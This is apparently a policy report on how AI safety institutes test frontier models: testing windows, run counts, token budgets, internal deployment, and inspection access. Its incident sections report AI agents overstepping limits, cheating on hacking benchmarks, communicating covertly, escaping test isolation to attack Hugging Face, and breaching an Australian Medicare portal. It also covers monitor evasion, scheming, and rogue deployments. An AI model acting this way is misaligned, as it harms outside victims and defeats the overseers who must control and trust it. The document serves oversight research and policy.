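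UK AISI's estimates for its three tiers of testing suggest how much testing fits in these periods. One week is enough for only the light, automated tier at best. Twenty business days would be enough for the first two tiers and, if those went quickly, part of the third or some time for the developer to respond. All three tiers need five to seven weeks if the third takes three weeks. UK AISI published these estimates in 2024, when models attempted much shorter tasks.

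Outsiders can't work out from the institutes' reports how long they had to test 2026 models. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives the number of runs and the computing budget but not the number of days. Publication dates don't help either. UK AISI published its results on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet four weeks after the model's release. It published its results on GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks on 28 September 2026, also after that model's release. Developers get the results before the public does, so the publication date is little evidence of whether a warning reached the company in time.

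### What ten runs can establish

UK AISI's best-known cyber test shows how much results depend on the number of attempts. The test, called The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

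UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute then received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. That was double the earlier version's success rate, but ten runs of each version are too few to establish that the model improved.

A 95% Wilson interval gives a range of true success rates that fit an observed result, and it works reasonably well for small samples. If *x* is the observed success rate and *n* the number of runs, the interval is

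( *x* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *x*(1 − *x*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* ), with *z* = 1.96

These are the intervals for success rates of 30% and 60% at different numbers of runs:

| Runs of each version | Interval around 30% | Interval around 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11–60% | 31–83% |
| 40 | 18–45% | 45–74% |
| 100 | 22–40% | 50–69% |

With ten runs of each version, both could have a true success rate of 45%. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a difference, so it helps to compare the two results directly. If the versions were equally good, the nine successes in the 20 runs would split at least as unevenly as three and six about 37% of the time (by Fisher's exact test). If the true rates really were 30% and 60%, a tester would need about 42 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

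UK AISI may well be right that the newer checkpoint is stronger. The checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, a second simulated attack that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. One success is enough to show that a model can carry out an attack, but ten runs are a weak basis for other kinds of feedback, such as telling a developer whether a late change to the model made it less dangerous.

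Repeats need not add many days, since a tester with enough computing capacity can run them at the same time. They are often affordable too. In tests with the security company Irregular in March 2026, each attempt cost UK AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60, according to UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. At the average price, 84 attempts at one task would cost about $840. Repeating a whole set of tasks on several models costs more.

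Testers can save some of that by stopping once a result is precise enough. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduced a program that does this. In trials on public benchmarks, the program saved 57% to 97% of the planned runs with no effect on the score estimates. It requires more data when a model seems to succeed less than 1% of the time, because the purpose of a test can be to find a single rare success. Stopping early saves much less in a test with only ten runs, and it would be sensible to keep testing when a comparison is as uncertain as the one between the two Mythos checkpoints.

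### Computing budgets

More repeats won't help if the tester stops every attempt too early. Testers usually set a token budget, a limit on how much text the model can process in one attempt. UK AISI varied this limit in *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) and found that no model it tested could finish The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who allowed 10 million would have recorded no successes, even in a thousand runs.

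The token budget also affects estimates of how long a task a model can manage. UK AISI estimated that, with 2.5 million tokens, the leading models could complete 80% of cyber tasks that would take a person roughly two hours. With 50 million tokens, the estimate rose to 14 hours, or nearly two working days. A minister who saw only the first figure would underestimate how much the models could do for an attacker.

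UK AISI found that the number of tokens a task requires rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those often matter most for judging how dangerous a model is.

The work with Irregular suggests that each further gain in success takes more tokens than the last. Success rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled, and about 8% of UK AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The institute gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of a little over five percentage points per doubling. If the pattern continued, the next five points would take another 50 million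 tokens per attempt.

Small token budgets can also hide how fast models are improving, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the past year, the trend in UK AISI's cyber estimates was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The institute still uses the smaller limit for some comparisons because, without it, the best models succeed so often on its narrow cyber tasks that it can't calculate how long a task they can handle.

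Larger budgets don't raise scores on every test. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. UK AISI thinks larger budgets help most where a model can check its own work, as it can when it runs code or tries an attack. So the finding is a strong reason to distrust low cyber scores from tests with small budgets, but a much weaker reason to distrust low scores in biology, which the study did not cover.

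A tester can check whether the budget was large enough by running the same tasks at several budgets. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, that score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. UK AISI says it now tests this way and is looking for methods to predict results at large budgets from runs at smaller ones. Such methods would be especially useful before a release, because a larger budget makes each attempt take longer as well as cost more.

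### Long tasks in a short window

A tester can run 40 attempts at once, but can't finish one attempt 40 times faster by splitting it across 40 computers. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15 hours for UK AISI's hardest network, so eight consecutive runs would take five days of round-the-clock testing. Eight consecutive runs of a one-hour task would fit into one working day.

This matters most for elicitation, because each round depends on the last. The tester works out what went wrong, changes the prompt or the tools, and tries again. With a 15-hour task, a team gets roughly one round a day. If a broken tool stops the model in hour 14, the team loses one of its five days.

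The problem will grow if models keep taking on longer work. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, and later models exceeded that trend. If the running time of a suitably hard test doubles at the same pace, a window that once had room for eight consecutive runs would have room for only one after 14 months. Faster models could offset some of this. UK AISI says tests are growing longer and more expensive while release cycles leave less time to run them.

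A one-week testing window could therefore produce worse feedback over time, even if its length didn't change. The institute would still deliver a report, but the report would rely increasingly on short tasks that the best models already pass.

### A model that changes during the test

An institute could get more time by testing a checkpoint while the developer is still training the model, but that checkpoint may be a version that nobody will use. If the institute waits for the final version, few days remain for anyone to act on the results.

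In April, UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower. A newer checkpoint finished it. The April report was correct about the version tested, but it soon no longer held for the model in general. UK AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change the institute's estimates, even without a new release.

Some findings are more likely than others to hold after such changes. If an early checkpoint can break into a network, the final one probably can too, since developers mostly train models to become more capable. A finding that the checkpoint lacks a dangerous ability is less likely to hold, because the model may gain that ability in the last weeks of training. Safeguards may end up stronger or weaker than they were in testing, as developers often add or adjust filters shortly before a launch.

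Institutes could run the long tests on an early checkpoint, as UK AISI has considered, and then repeat a small part of them on the final model. But even if the last weeks of training doubled a model's success rate from 30% to 60%, ten runs of each version would usually be too few to show that the rate had risen.

Many short tasks would give a more precise comparison, unless the model already passes them all. Mythos Preview completed the six longest of UK AISI's narrow cyber tasks every time, even with the small token budget, so those six can be used to detect only a decline in a later version, not an improvement.

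Developers can make earlier testing more useful by saying what changed between the two versions. If the developer only added a filter, the institute can concentrate on safeguards. If the developer trained the model on programming for another month, the institute needs to repeat the cyber tests. Early cooperation of this kind has some precedent. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received systems at several stages of development and that their findings led to changes in its defences.

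### The developers' case for short windows

Every week of testing can cost a developer a week of sales, and it gives competitors time to catch up. At the rate UK AISI estimated in February, the length of cyber tasks that leading models can complete grows by about 15% in four weeks. A company that holds back a finished model for that long loses part of its lead, and rivals that have no agreement with an institute don't face the same delay.

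Longer testing windows also take up more staff time and give the model more time to change. Charnock and colleagues accept that short tests can give some confidence that a model stays within acceptable limits. A week may be enough for a minor update to a model that an institute already knows well.

The case for a short window is weaker when a model is much more capable than the last one. Short windows rely on existing tests, which are least informative when a model is too capable for them. The developer can also reduce the delay from a longer window by letting testing start on a good checkpoint while it is still preparing the launch. Many of the 20 days then cost it no sales. The release is delayed mainly by the last days, when the institute confirms its results on the final version and the developer fixes the problems the institute found.

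A fixed number of days for every model, whether five or 20, is therefore hard to defend. UK AISI's tiers are a better starting point because they add time when early results are worrying, but they only work if the developer agrees in advance to extend the window after a worrying result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers can currently substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information.

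### Testing after release

An institute can also keep testing after a model is released. It then has the final version and no launch date to meet, and it can try methods nobody had thought of before the release. CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent by testing the released product, and OpenAI could still fix them because it ran the product on its own servers.

Testing a model again after release is useful even when the pre-release test was thorough. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding about an AI system can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, as the developer changes the model or the software around it. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. UK AISI has listed events that could call for a new test, such as a major update, the addition of web search, or an outside discovery that improves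 what existing models can do.

People may already have misused the model by the time a test after launch finds the danger. If the developer also withdraws the special access it gave the institute before launch, the testers face the same filters as customers, and commercial query limits may prevent them from collecting enough runs.

A gradual release reduces the first of these risks. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners, which meant that far fewer people could misuse it while testing continued. An institute could use such a period to run the long tests that didn't fit before the launch, and report the results before the wider release. The developer would need to firmly agree to wait for those results, because otherwise it may open the model to everyone before the institute has finished.

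### The dispute over British access in autumn 2026

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to UK AISI. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, it was the first major model a developer had withheld from the institute before launch, though comparable American organisations did get access. At about the same time, UK AISI still tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, as the institute's director confirmed in a letter quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

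Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them (cited in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). An American official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners.

If one institute must wait for another to finish, it may have little or no time to test before launch. Suppose a developer has a model ready 30 days before launch. If the American review takes 20 days, UK AISI has ten left, and if it takes all 30, the British test starts on launch day. Testing at the same time would give both institutes the full 30 days. The American concern is a stronger reason to delay a powerful model's public release than to delay a confidential test by an ally, provided that the ally can keep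 the model secure. The request put UK AISI second, although Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher and the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, said that it had more overall capacity than CAISI.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models. Ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely, so it is unclear how many models it missed or received late.

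The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks. By then, Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1. ENISA's findings could still help European organisations defend themselves, but they came too late to affect the release of Mythos 5. Narayan was confident that Britain would be able to test the latest models, though he told The Indian Express that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

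## Models used inside the company

A developer's staff may have been using a model for weeks or months before an institute begins testing it. In that time, the model may have written company code, run experiments or prepared training data for its successor. An institute that starts with the version meant for release therefore starts late, and it may never test a model that the company doesn't release.

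*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. They wrote the report for Apollo Research, the outside evaluator that has tested Anthropic's models. Using a model internally is hard to separate from developing it, because a company's training and evaluation runs also give agents tools and tasks on its real computers. OpenAI's best-known incidents of 2026 began in such runs.

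Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), staff got access to an early version on 24 February. Anthropic published the card on 7 April. If UK AISI had received the model 20 business days before that date, the minimum in the EU's Code of Practice, it would have begun testing about two weeks after Anthropic's staff got access.

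Early training results worried Anthropic enough that it held a 24-hour alignment review before opening Mythos Preview to widespread internal use. The review, which Anthropic had never done for an earlier model, checked whether the model would damage the company's infrastructure. This was a sensible precaution, but 24 hours is short even compared with the week or less that outside evaluators had for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model passed the review. Anthropic later described several problematic actions by early internal versions. It also found oversights in its evaluation process that could have led it to underestimate what its models could do and to trust the monitoring of reasoning traces too much.

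Government organisations were among the outside groups that tested Mythos Preview, and Anthropic used their results in its risk assessment. But most of the evaluations in the card tested the final snapshot, and staff had started using an earlier one. Anthropic also publishes regular risk reports, but when it announced Mythos Preview, the latest report covered no model more capable than Claude Opus 4.6. For six weeks, employees used a more capable model than any covered in the public reports.

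### Why internal use has risks of its own

Stix and colleagues describe three ways an internal model can differ from the product. It may have fewer safeguards and wider permissions. Some employees and other AI systems may have special access to it. The company may also use it for its most valuable work, especially AI research.

Stix and colleagues worry most about a scheming model, one that secretly pursues goals its developers don't want. If a company used such a model to automate its research, the model could gain access to more and more resources and influence the next generation of models while staff believed everything was going well. In their other scenario, which doesn't require scheming, a company whose models speed up its own research could pull far ahead of its competitors without the government or the public knowing. The researchers think this concentration of power could disrupt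 democratic institutions.

Acharya and Delaney give more weight to threats from outsiders in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, a 2025 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They argue that a model well ahead of anything on the market is a prime target for theft, misuse and sabotage, including by foreign states, and that the industry's security is probably too weak to stop such attackers. They also expect that future models could copy themselves onto company servers without permission or corrupt the training of their successors. They recommend that the US government expand its evaluations to cover internal systems and use its intelligence to help defend companies.

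Much of this was speculative in 2025, and Stix and colleagues acknowledged that outsiders knew little about how the companies used models internally. Later events have supported part of the argument. Models have broken out of their restrictions inside a company, and for weeks the people in charge of security did not understand what was happening. Nobody has publicly documented a model that sabotaged its successor, and the concentrated-power scenario still depends on AI research accelerating much more than it has so far.

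Stix and colleagues predicted that companies might release less to keep their best models to themselves. Pre-release testing would then cover a shrinking share of the most capable models, even if every developer kept all its promises to the institutes.

### What an institute would need to observe

To judge the risk from internal use, an institute would need several kinds of evidence that a model can't supply:

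| What to observe | Why it matters | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Which models are in use | The most capable one may never go on sale | The developer's records of models and checkpoints |
| What permissions they have | An agent that can change training code can do more harm than a chatbot | Account settings, passwords and network rules |
| How staff monitor them | A record that nobody reads doesn't stop anything | Alerts, and tests of what the monitors miss |
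| What incidents occur | Rare behaviour may appear only across a huge number of runs | Logs and security reports |
| How staff respond | A warning helps only if it reaches someone who acts on it | Internal messages and interviews |

Even a perfect test of the final model would not answer these questions. Suppose an institute could establish that a model oversteps its instructions in exactly one run out of 100,000. Two companies each use that model for a million runs a month, so each can expect about ten violations. One company's monitors catch nine of them, while the other company has no monitors. The institute's result is the same for both, although the second company has ten times as many undetected violations. If the second company also lets its agents change security settings, the difference in risk is even larger.

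A test of the final model also comes after the developer has corrected the faults it found. If an early version misbehaved in March and the company trained that behaviour out by May, the institute will correctly report that the model behaves well, but it will not learn that staff used the misbehaving version for two months.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Most of the attack came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

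The agents were supposed to work separately and without the internet, but they could install software through Artifactory, a service on OpenAI's own network. They found they could also use it to leave each other messages and to fetch pages from the internet.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file |
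| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet through Artifactory |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to Artifactory |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity knocks Artifactory out, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the service; agents get back onto the internet and start a new message board |
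| 11–13 July | Agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers and collect passwords and other credentials |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | An OpenAI alert flags suspicious activity, and staff begin to stop the evaluation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |

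OpenAI's own alert came 68 days after the first note and eight days after the attack began. OpenAI then took only a day to reach Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, reports that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that it had already done so. Hugging Face had therefore acted before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

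The July attack might have been avoidable. The team that noticed the messages in late May did not convey their significance to the leaders who handled the outage on 5 July. Those leaders blocked one route to administrator access, removed exposed credentials and had the service rebuilt, which happened to wipe the message board, and the cyber evaluations then resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed, and failed to act on, several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

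The agents were looking for answers to ExploitGym, a very difficult set of hacking tasks. Before the incident, 198 of its 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among these. Most agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, but they expected the grader to check how they had found it as well, so they kept attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the grader did no such check, so the further attacks could not raise their scores.

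When OpenAI reviewed its records, it found that complicated cheating and forbidden communication between agents had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model. An institute with access to those records might have noticed the trend before July. That is easier to say in hindsight, since OpenAI found the trend with monitors it had improved using what it learned from the attack.

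Outside investigators saw only part of this history. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period excludes the first messages, the warning in late May, the response to the outage, and most of the following week, when agents took over one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI has been fairly frank about its mistakes, but outsiders still rely mainly on its own account of how its staff handled the warnings.

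### The Medicare breach

An earlier incident took much longer to come to light. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent had the task of researching medical spending in Australia. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Then it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament:

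| Australian date | Days since the breach | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | 0 | The agent gets into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | 54 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach |
| 10 September | 83 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | 84 | The agency's security staff notice the email |
| 15 September | 88 | They confirm that the vulnerability exists |
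| 19 September | 92 | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| 24 September | 97 | The government announces it |

The breach happened on 18 June US time, which was 19 June in Australia. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* uses the US date. Counting from that date to 10 September in Australia gives 84 days, but the gap was 83 days on either country's calendar.

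The damage appears to have been small. OpenAI wrote in its email that the model had found a way to make the server run commands without an account or password. The model read parts of some program files and settings, got a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records.

OpenAI did not notice the breach for up to 54 days, and found it only when the Hugging Face attack led it to review billions of past runs. It then waited at least 29 more days before telling Australia. In October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and conceded that it should have shared partial information sooner, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Better monitoring would shorten the first delay but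 not the second, which was a decision by people at the company.

Australia also lost time, because OpenAI's email sat for a day and a half in an inbox for tip-offs from the public. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that investigators would also ask why government systems had failed to detect the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Kwon agreed that without the email, the breach might never have been discovered. Australia's own AI Safety Institute heard about the incident three months late.

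OpenAI says it now monitors models in real time during training and tests. It told the government of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. That is much faster than 83 days, but it is only one case, and the company was under intense public pressure at the time.

By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents and was spending over $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records for more. CAISI's annual budget of $10 million would pay for about 20 days of that search. No institute could repeat such a review, so the realistic options are to check a sample of the developer's work or to trust it. The same limits apply when a developer reports finding no problems. Anthropic told the inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions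 of transcripts and found no similar breaches of Australian government sites, but nobody outside the company has the records to confirm this.

### What testing the final models could have caught

Outside testers had already found some of the capabilities and tendencies behind the Hugging Face attack. When it disclosed its part in the attack, OpenAI (2026) cited UK AISI's evaluation as evidence that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol could sustain complex cyber operations over long periods. METR had found in June that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated unusually often. Together, these results gave good reason to expect that such a model might attack someone to get the answers if it was stuck on a hard test and had a way onto the internet. GPT-5.6 Sol did take part, although in a smaller role. Its agents reproduced one of the exploits and copied private evaluation data into a public dataset.

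The main attacker was a different model, and no institute would have received it for a pre-release test, because OpenAI had no release planned. If UK AISI had tested it with a simulated internet, as it later did with GPT-6 Astra, it might well have seen the model attack outsiders. It would have been less likely to see agents from separate runs cooperate, because an agent tested alone has no others to communicate with. Tests on the institute's own computers could not have found the weaknesses in OpenAI's installation of Artifactory or revealed that one team's warning had not reached another.

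A test of the finished product might even have been misleading about OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the company's production guardrails would have detected the activity as unsafe. If so, an institute that tested the product with those guardrails on could have correctly reported that they worked. But OpenAI had switched off its production classifiers for the evaluation to measure the models' full ability, so Hugging Face did not have the protection that the guardrails gave to potential targets of OpenAI's customers.

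The Medicare breach would have been harder to anticipate because the agent was doing ordinary research, which a standard cyber test wouldn't include. An institute could build a test with hundreds of harmless questions whose answers lie behind weak security on simulated websites, and count how often the model breaks in. The test could detect this behavior if it were common, but would probably miss it if it were rare. Even from a successful test, Australia would have learned only that such a breach could happen, not that Medicare had been breached in June.

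### What METR saw inside four companies

METR has seen more of how companies use their models internally than a pre-release test can show. For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information on how the companies used them. METR wanted to know what the agents inside these companies could do, whether they would attempt something harmful, and whether an attempt would get past the safeguards. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the work.

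METR measured the agents' ability using information from the companies, six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. Agents were already doing significant engineering work at the companies. When progress was easy to check, they finished software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an adversary would do.

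To judge whether agents would attempt harm, METR relied mostly on real incidents and gave little weight to staged demonstrations of bad behaviour. It collected incidents from system cards, private reports from the companies and cheating in its own tests, and rated each by how far the agent had exceeded its instructions and how much it had tried to hide what it did. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as if they had finished. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.

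The companies' monitoring systems varied in quality but caught many instances of harmful behaviour. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and managed to disable or fool the monitors with modest effort. The researcher had a large advantage over a real model because nobody monitored the notes and planning behind the attempts, which METR thinks the monitors would have caught almost immediately. METR therefore judged that current models would find the same thing very hard, because they have to plan in reasoning text that the company can read. This judgement may soon be out of date, since OpenAI has said that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor.

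METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It did not think they could hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep one going against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

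The events at OpenAI fit this judgement quite well. OpenAI had started the runs itself, so its agents were not fully rogue, but they pursued projects of their own for weeks without the people in charge knowing. They did not stay hidden for long once OpenAI investigated. METR's reassurance was about what happens when a company investigates, but for most of May and June nobody at OpenAI was looking where they would have found the agents' activity.

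METR prefers periodic reviews of a whole company to assessments of one model at release, at least for the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions. This preference is reasonable, because reviewers in June would have had reason to ask about unauthorised agent activity whether or not OpenAI was about to launch anything. Reviews would still need to be frequent, since only 60 days passed between the first note and the attack on Hugging Face. METR wrote its summary for its funders and describes its own work there very favourably. The exercise covered four companies that had agreed to take part, and did not include xAI or any Chinese developer.

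Government institutes have had some view of these systems. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had tested some developers' internal monitors.

### Duties to report internal use

Lawmakers have begun to require some information about internal models. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a 2026 IAPS guide by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, compares SB 53, California's law on transparency in frontier AI; the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law, which takes effect in January 2027; and the EU's Code of Practice. All three require frontier developers to make and carry out plans for managing the risks of internal use, and to produce risk reports that describe their safeguards and the remaining risk.

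California's law requires large developers to send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. In Europe, reports under the Code go to the European Commission's AI Office. None of the three sets of rules makes UK AISI or CAISI a recipient. An institute may still see a report if a developer or regulator chooses to share it.

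A quarterly schedule is slow for tracking internal use. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before its announcement, a period that could fall entirely between two quarterly summaries. Maheshwari and colleagues instead recommend that whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, it write a report arguing why this is safe. To keep the work manageable, they would generally limit the reports to the company's most capable or highest-risk internal model. They want companies to give regulators most of the evidence on insider threats in confidence, because publishing it could help the insiders.

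Their guide would give regulators a consistent account of the models in use and the safeguards around them, but it is only a proposal, and companies may file much less detailed reports. A larger problem is that the developer writes the report and can't include what its own staff have missed. If OpenAI had filed a careful and honest report on 6 July, the leaders who had just dealt with the outage would not have known to mention that agents were secretly communicating.

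Incident reporting would cover some of what these risk reports leave out. Australia's government is considering mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome such a rule. Whether the rule would have helped in June depends on when the reporting period starts. With a deadline of 48 hours after discovery, the government would have been told by 14 August at the latest, almost four weeks before OpenAI's email, but the deadline would not have affected the 54 days before that.

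### The developers' reasons for confidentiality

Competition is the most obvious reason for a company not to disclose its internal models. Rivals who saw a list of them would learn how far ahead the company is and perhaps which research methods are working. Stix and colleagues expect this motive to grow stronger if models begin to automate AI research, because the leading company could then use its models to extend its lead.

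Security is a better argument. An account of which models a company runs, what each can reach and where the monitors are weak would be close to instructions for a thief. Acharya and Delaney strengthen this argument, perhaps more than they intended, because the more attractive internal models are to foreign states, the more dangerous it is to spread details about them. An institute holding these details for several companies would itself become a target, and UK AISI's trouble with its own cyber tests in July won't have reassured developers.

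Early information can also be wrong. In its disclosure of 21 July, OpenAI described the main attacker as a "pre-release model". A week later it corrected this, saying the model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. And when agents discover an unknown flaw in widely used software, as they did in Artifactory, publishing the details before the maker has fixed it would put other users at risk.

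These are mostly arguments against telling the public. Stix and colleagues propose sharing the sensitive material only with selected people, including cleared staff and relevant government agencies. They suggest that governments could offer something in return, such as access to energy or help with security. That may be more realistic than appealing to goodwill, since a company otherwise gains little from reporting an embarrassing incident in confidence.

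The case for confidentiality is weakest when it means not telling a victim. OpenAI could have warned Services Australia in August about the security flaw in its server without revealing anything about the model that found it.

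## Embedded evaluators and powers of inspection

An institute that waits for a finished model learns little about how the company uses its models. Developers can reveal more of this by taking in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work at the company with some of the access its employees have. Governments can also pass laws that let officials demand documents and access. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began taking in evaluators, and the European Commission's powers over frontier models took effect. Neither change gave UK AISI or CAISI a new right to see a model.

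### The September pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to giving independent evaluators employee-level access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a matching promise on 12 September, according to AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Later that month, executives of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House document in which they agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports.

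The White House wording requires much less than employee-like access. A company could satisfy it by hiring an auditor to read its safety policies for a week.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint shortly before release misses risks from internal deployment and from the company's own procedures, and that the model may recognise the test. An embedded evaluator can partly avoid the last problem by reading records of the model's real work, where there was no test to recognise.

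Apollo says that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. That is largely right, although earlier tests of GPT-5.6 Sol had given some warning. Apollo has a stake in this claim, because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR employee-like access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

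Excluding architecture from METR's access could matter more than it seems. OpenAI changed its architecture in GPT-6 Astra by using recurrent depth, which left part of the model's reasoning outside readable text. If Anthropic made a similar change, METR might notice that the reasoning traces had become less informative but be unable to find out why. Without customer data, METR also can't check how the models behave when customers use them.

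Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. These terms came out of difficult negotiations. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

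Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact | None named |
| 3 | Employee-like | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

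Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It therefore wants evaluators to review this material and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public. METR's first reports, three weeks later, included more of the conclusions than of the evidence.

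One of them, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR published this even though Anthropic could not have welcomed it, which is good evidence that the right to publish without a veto works in practice.

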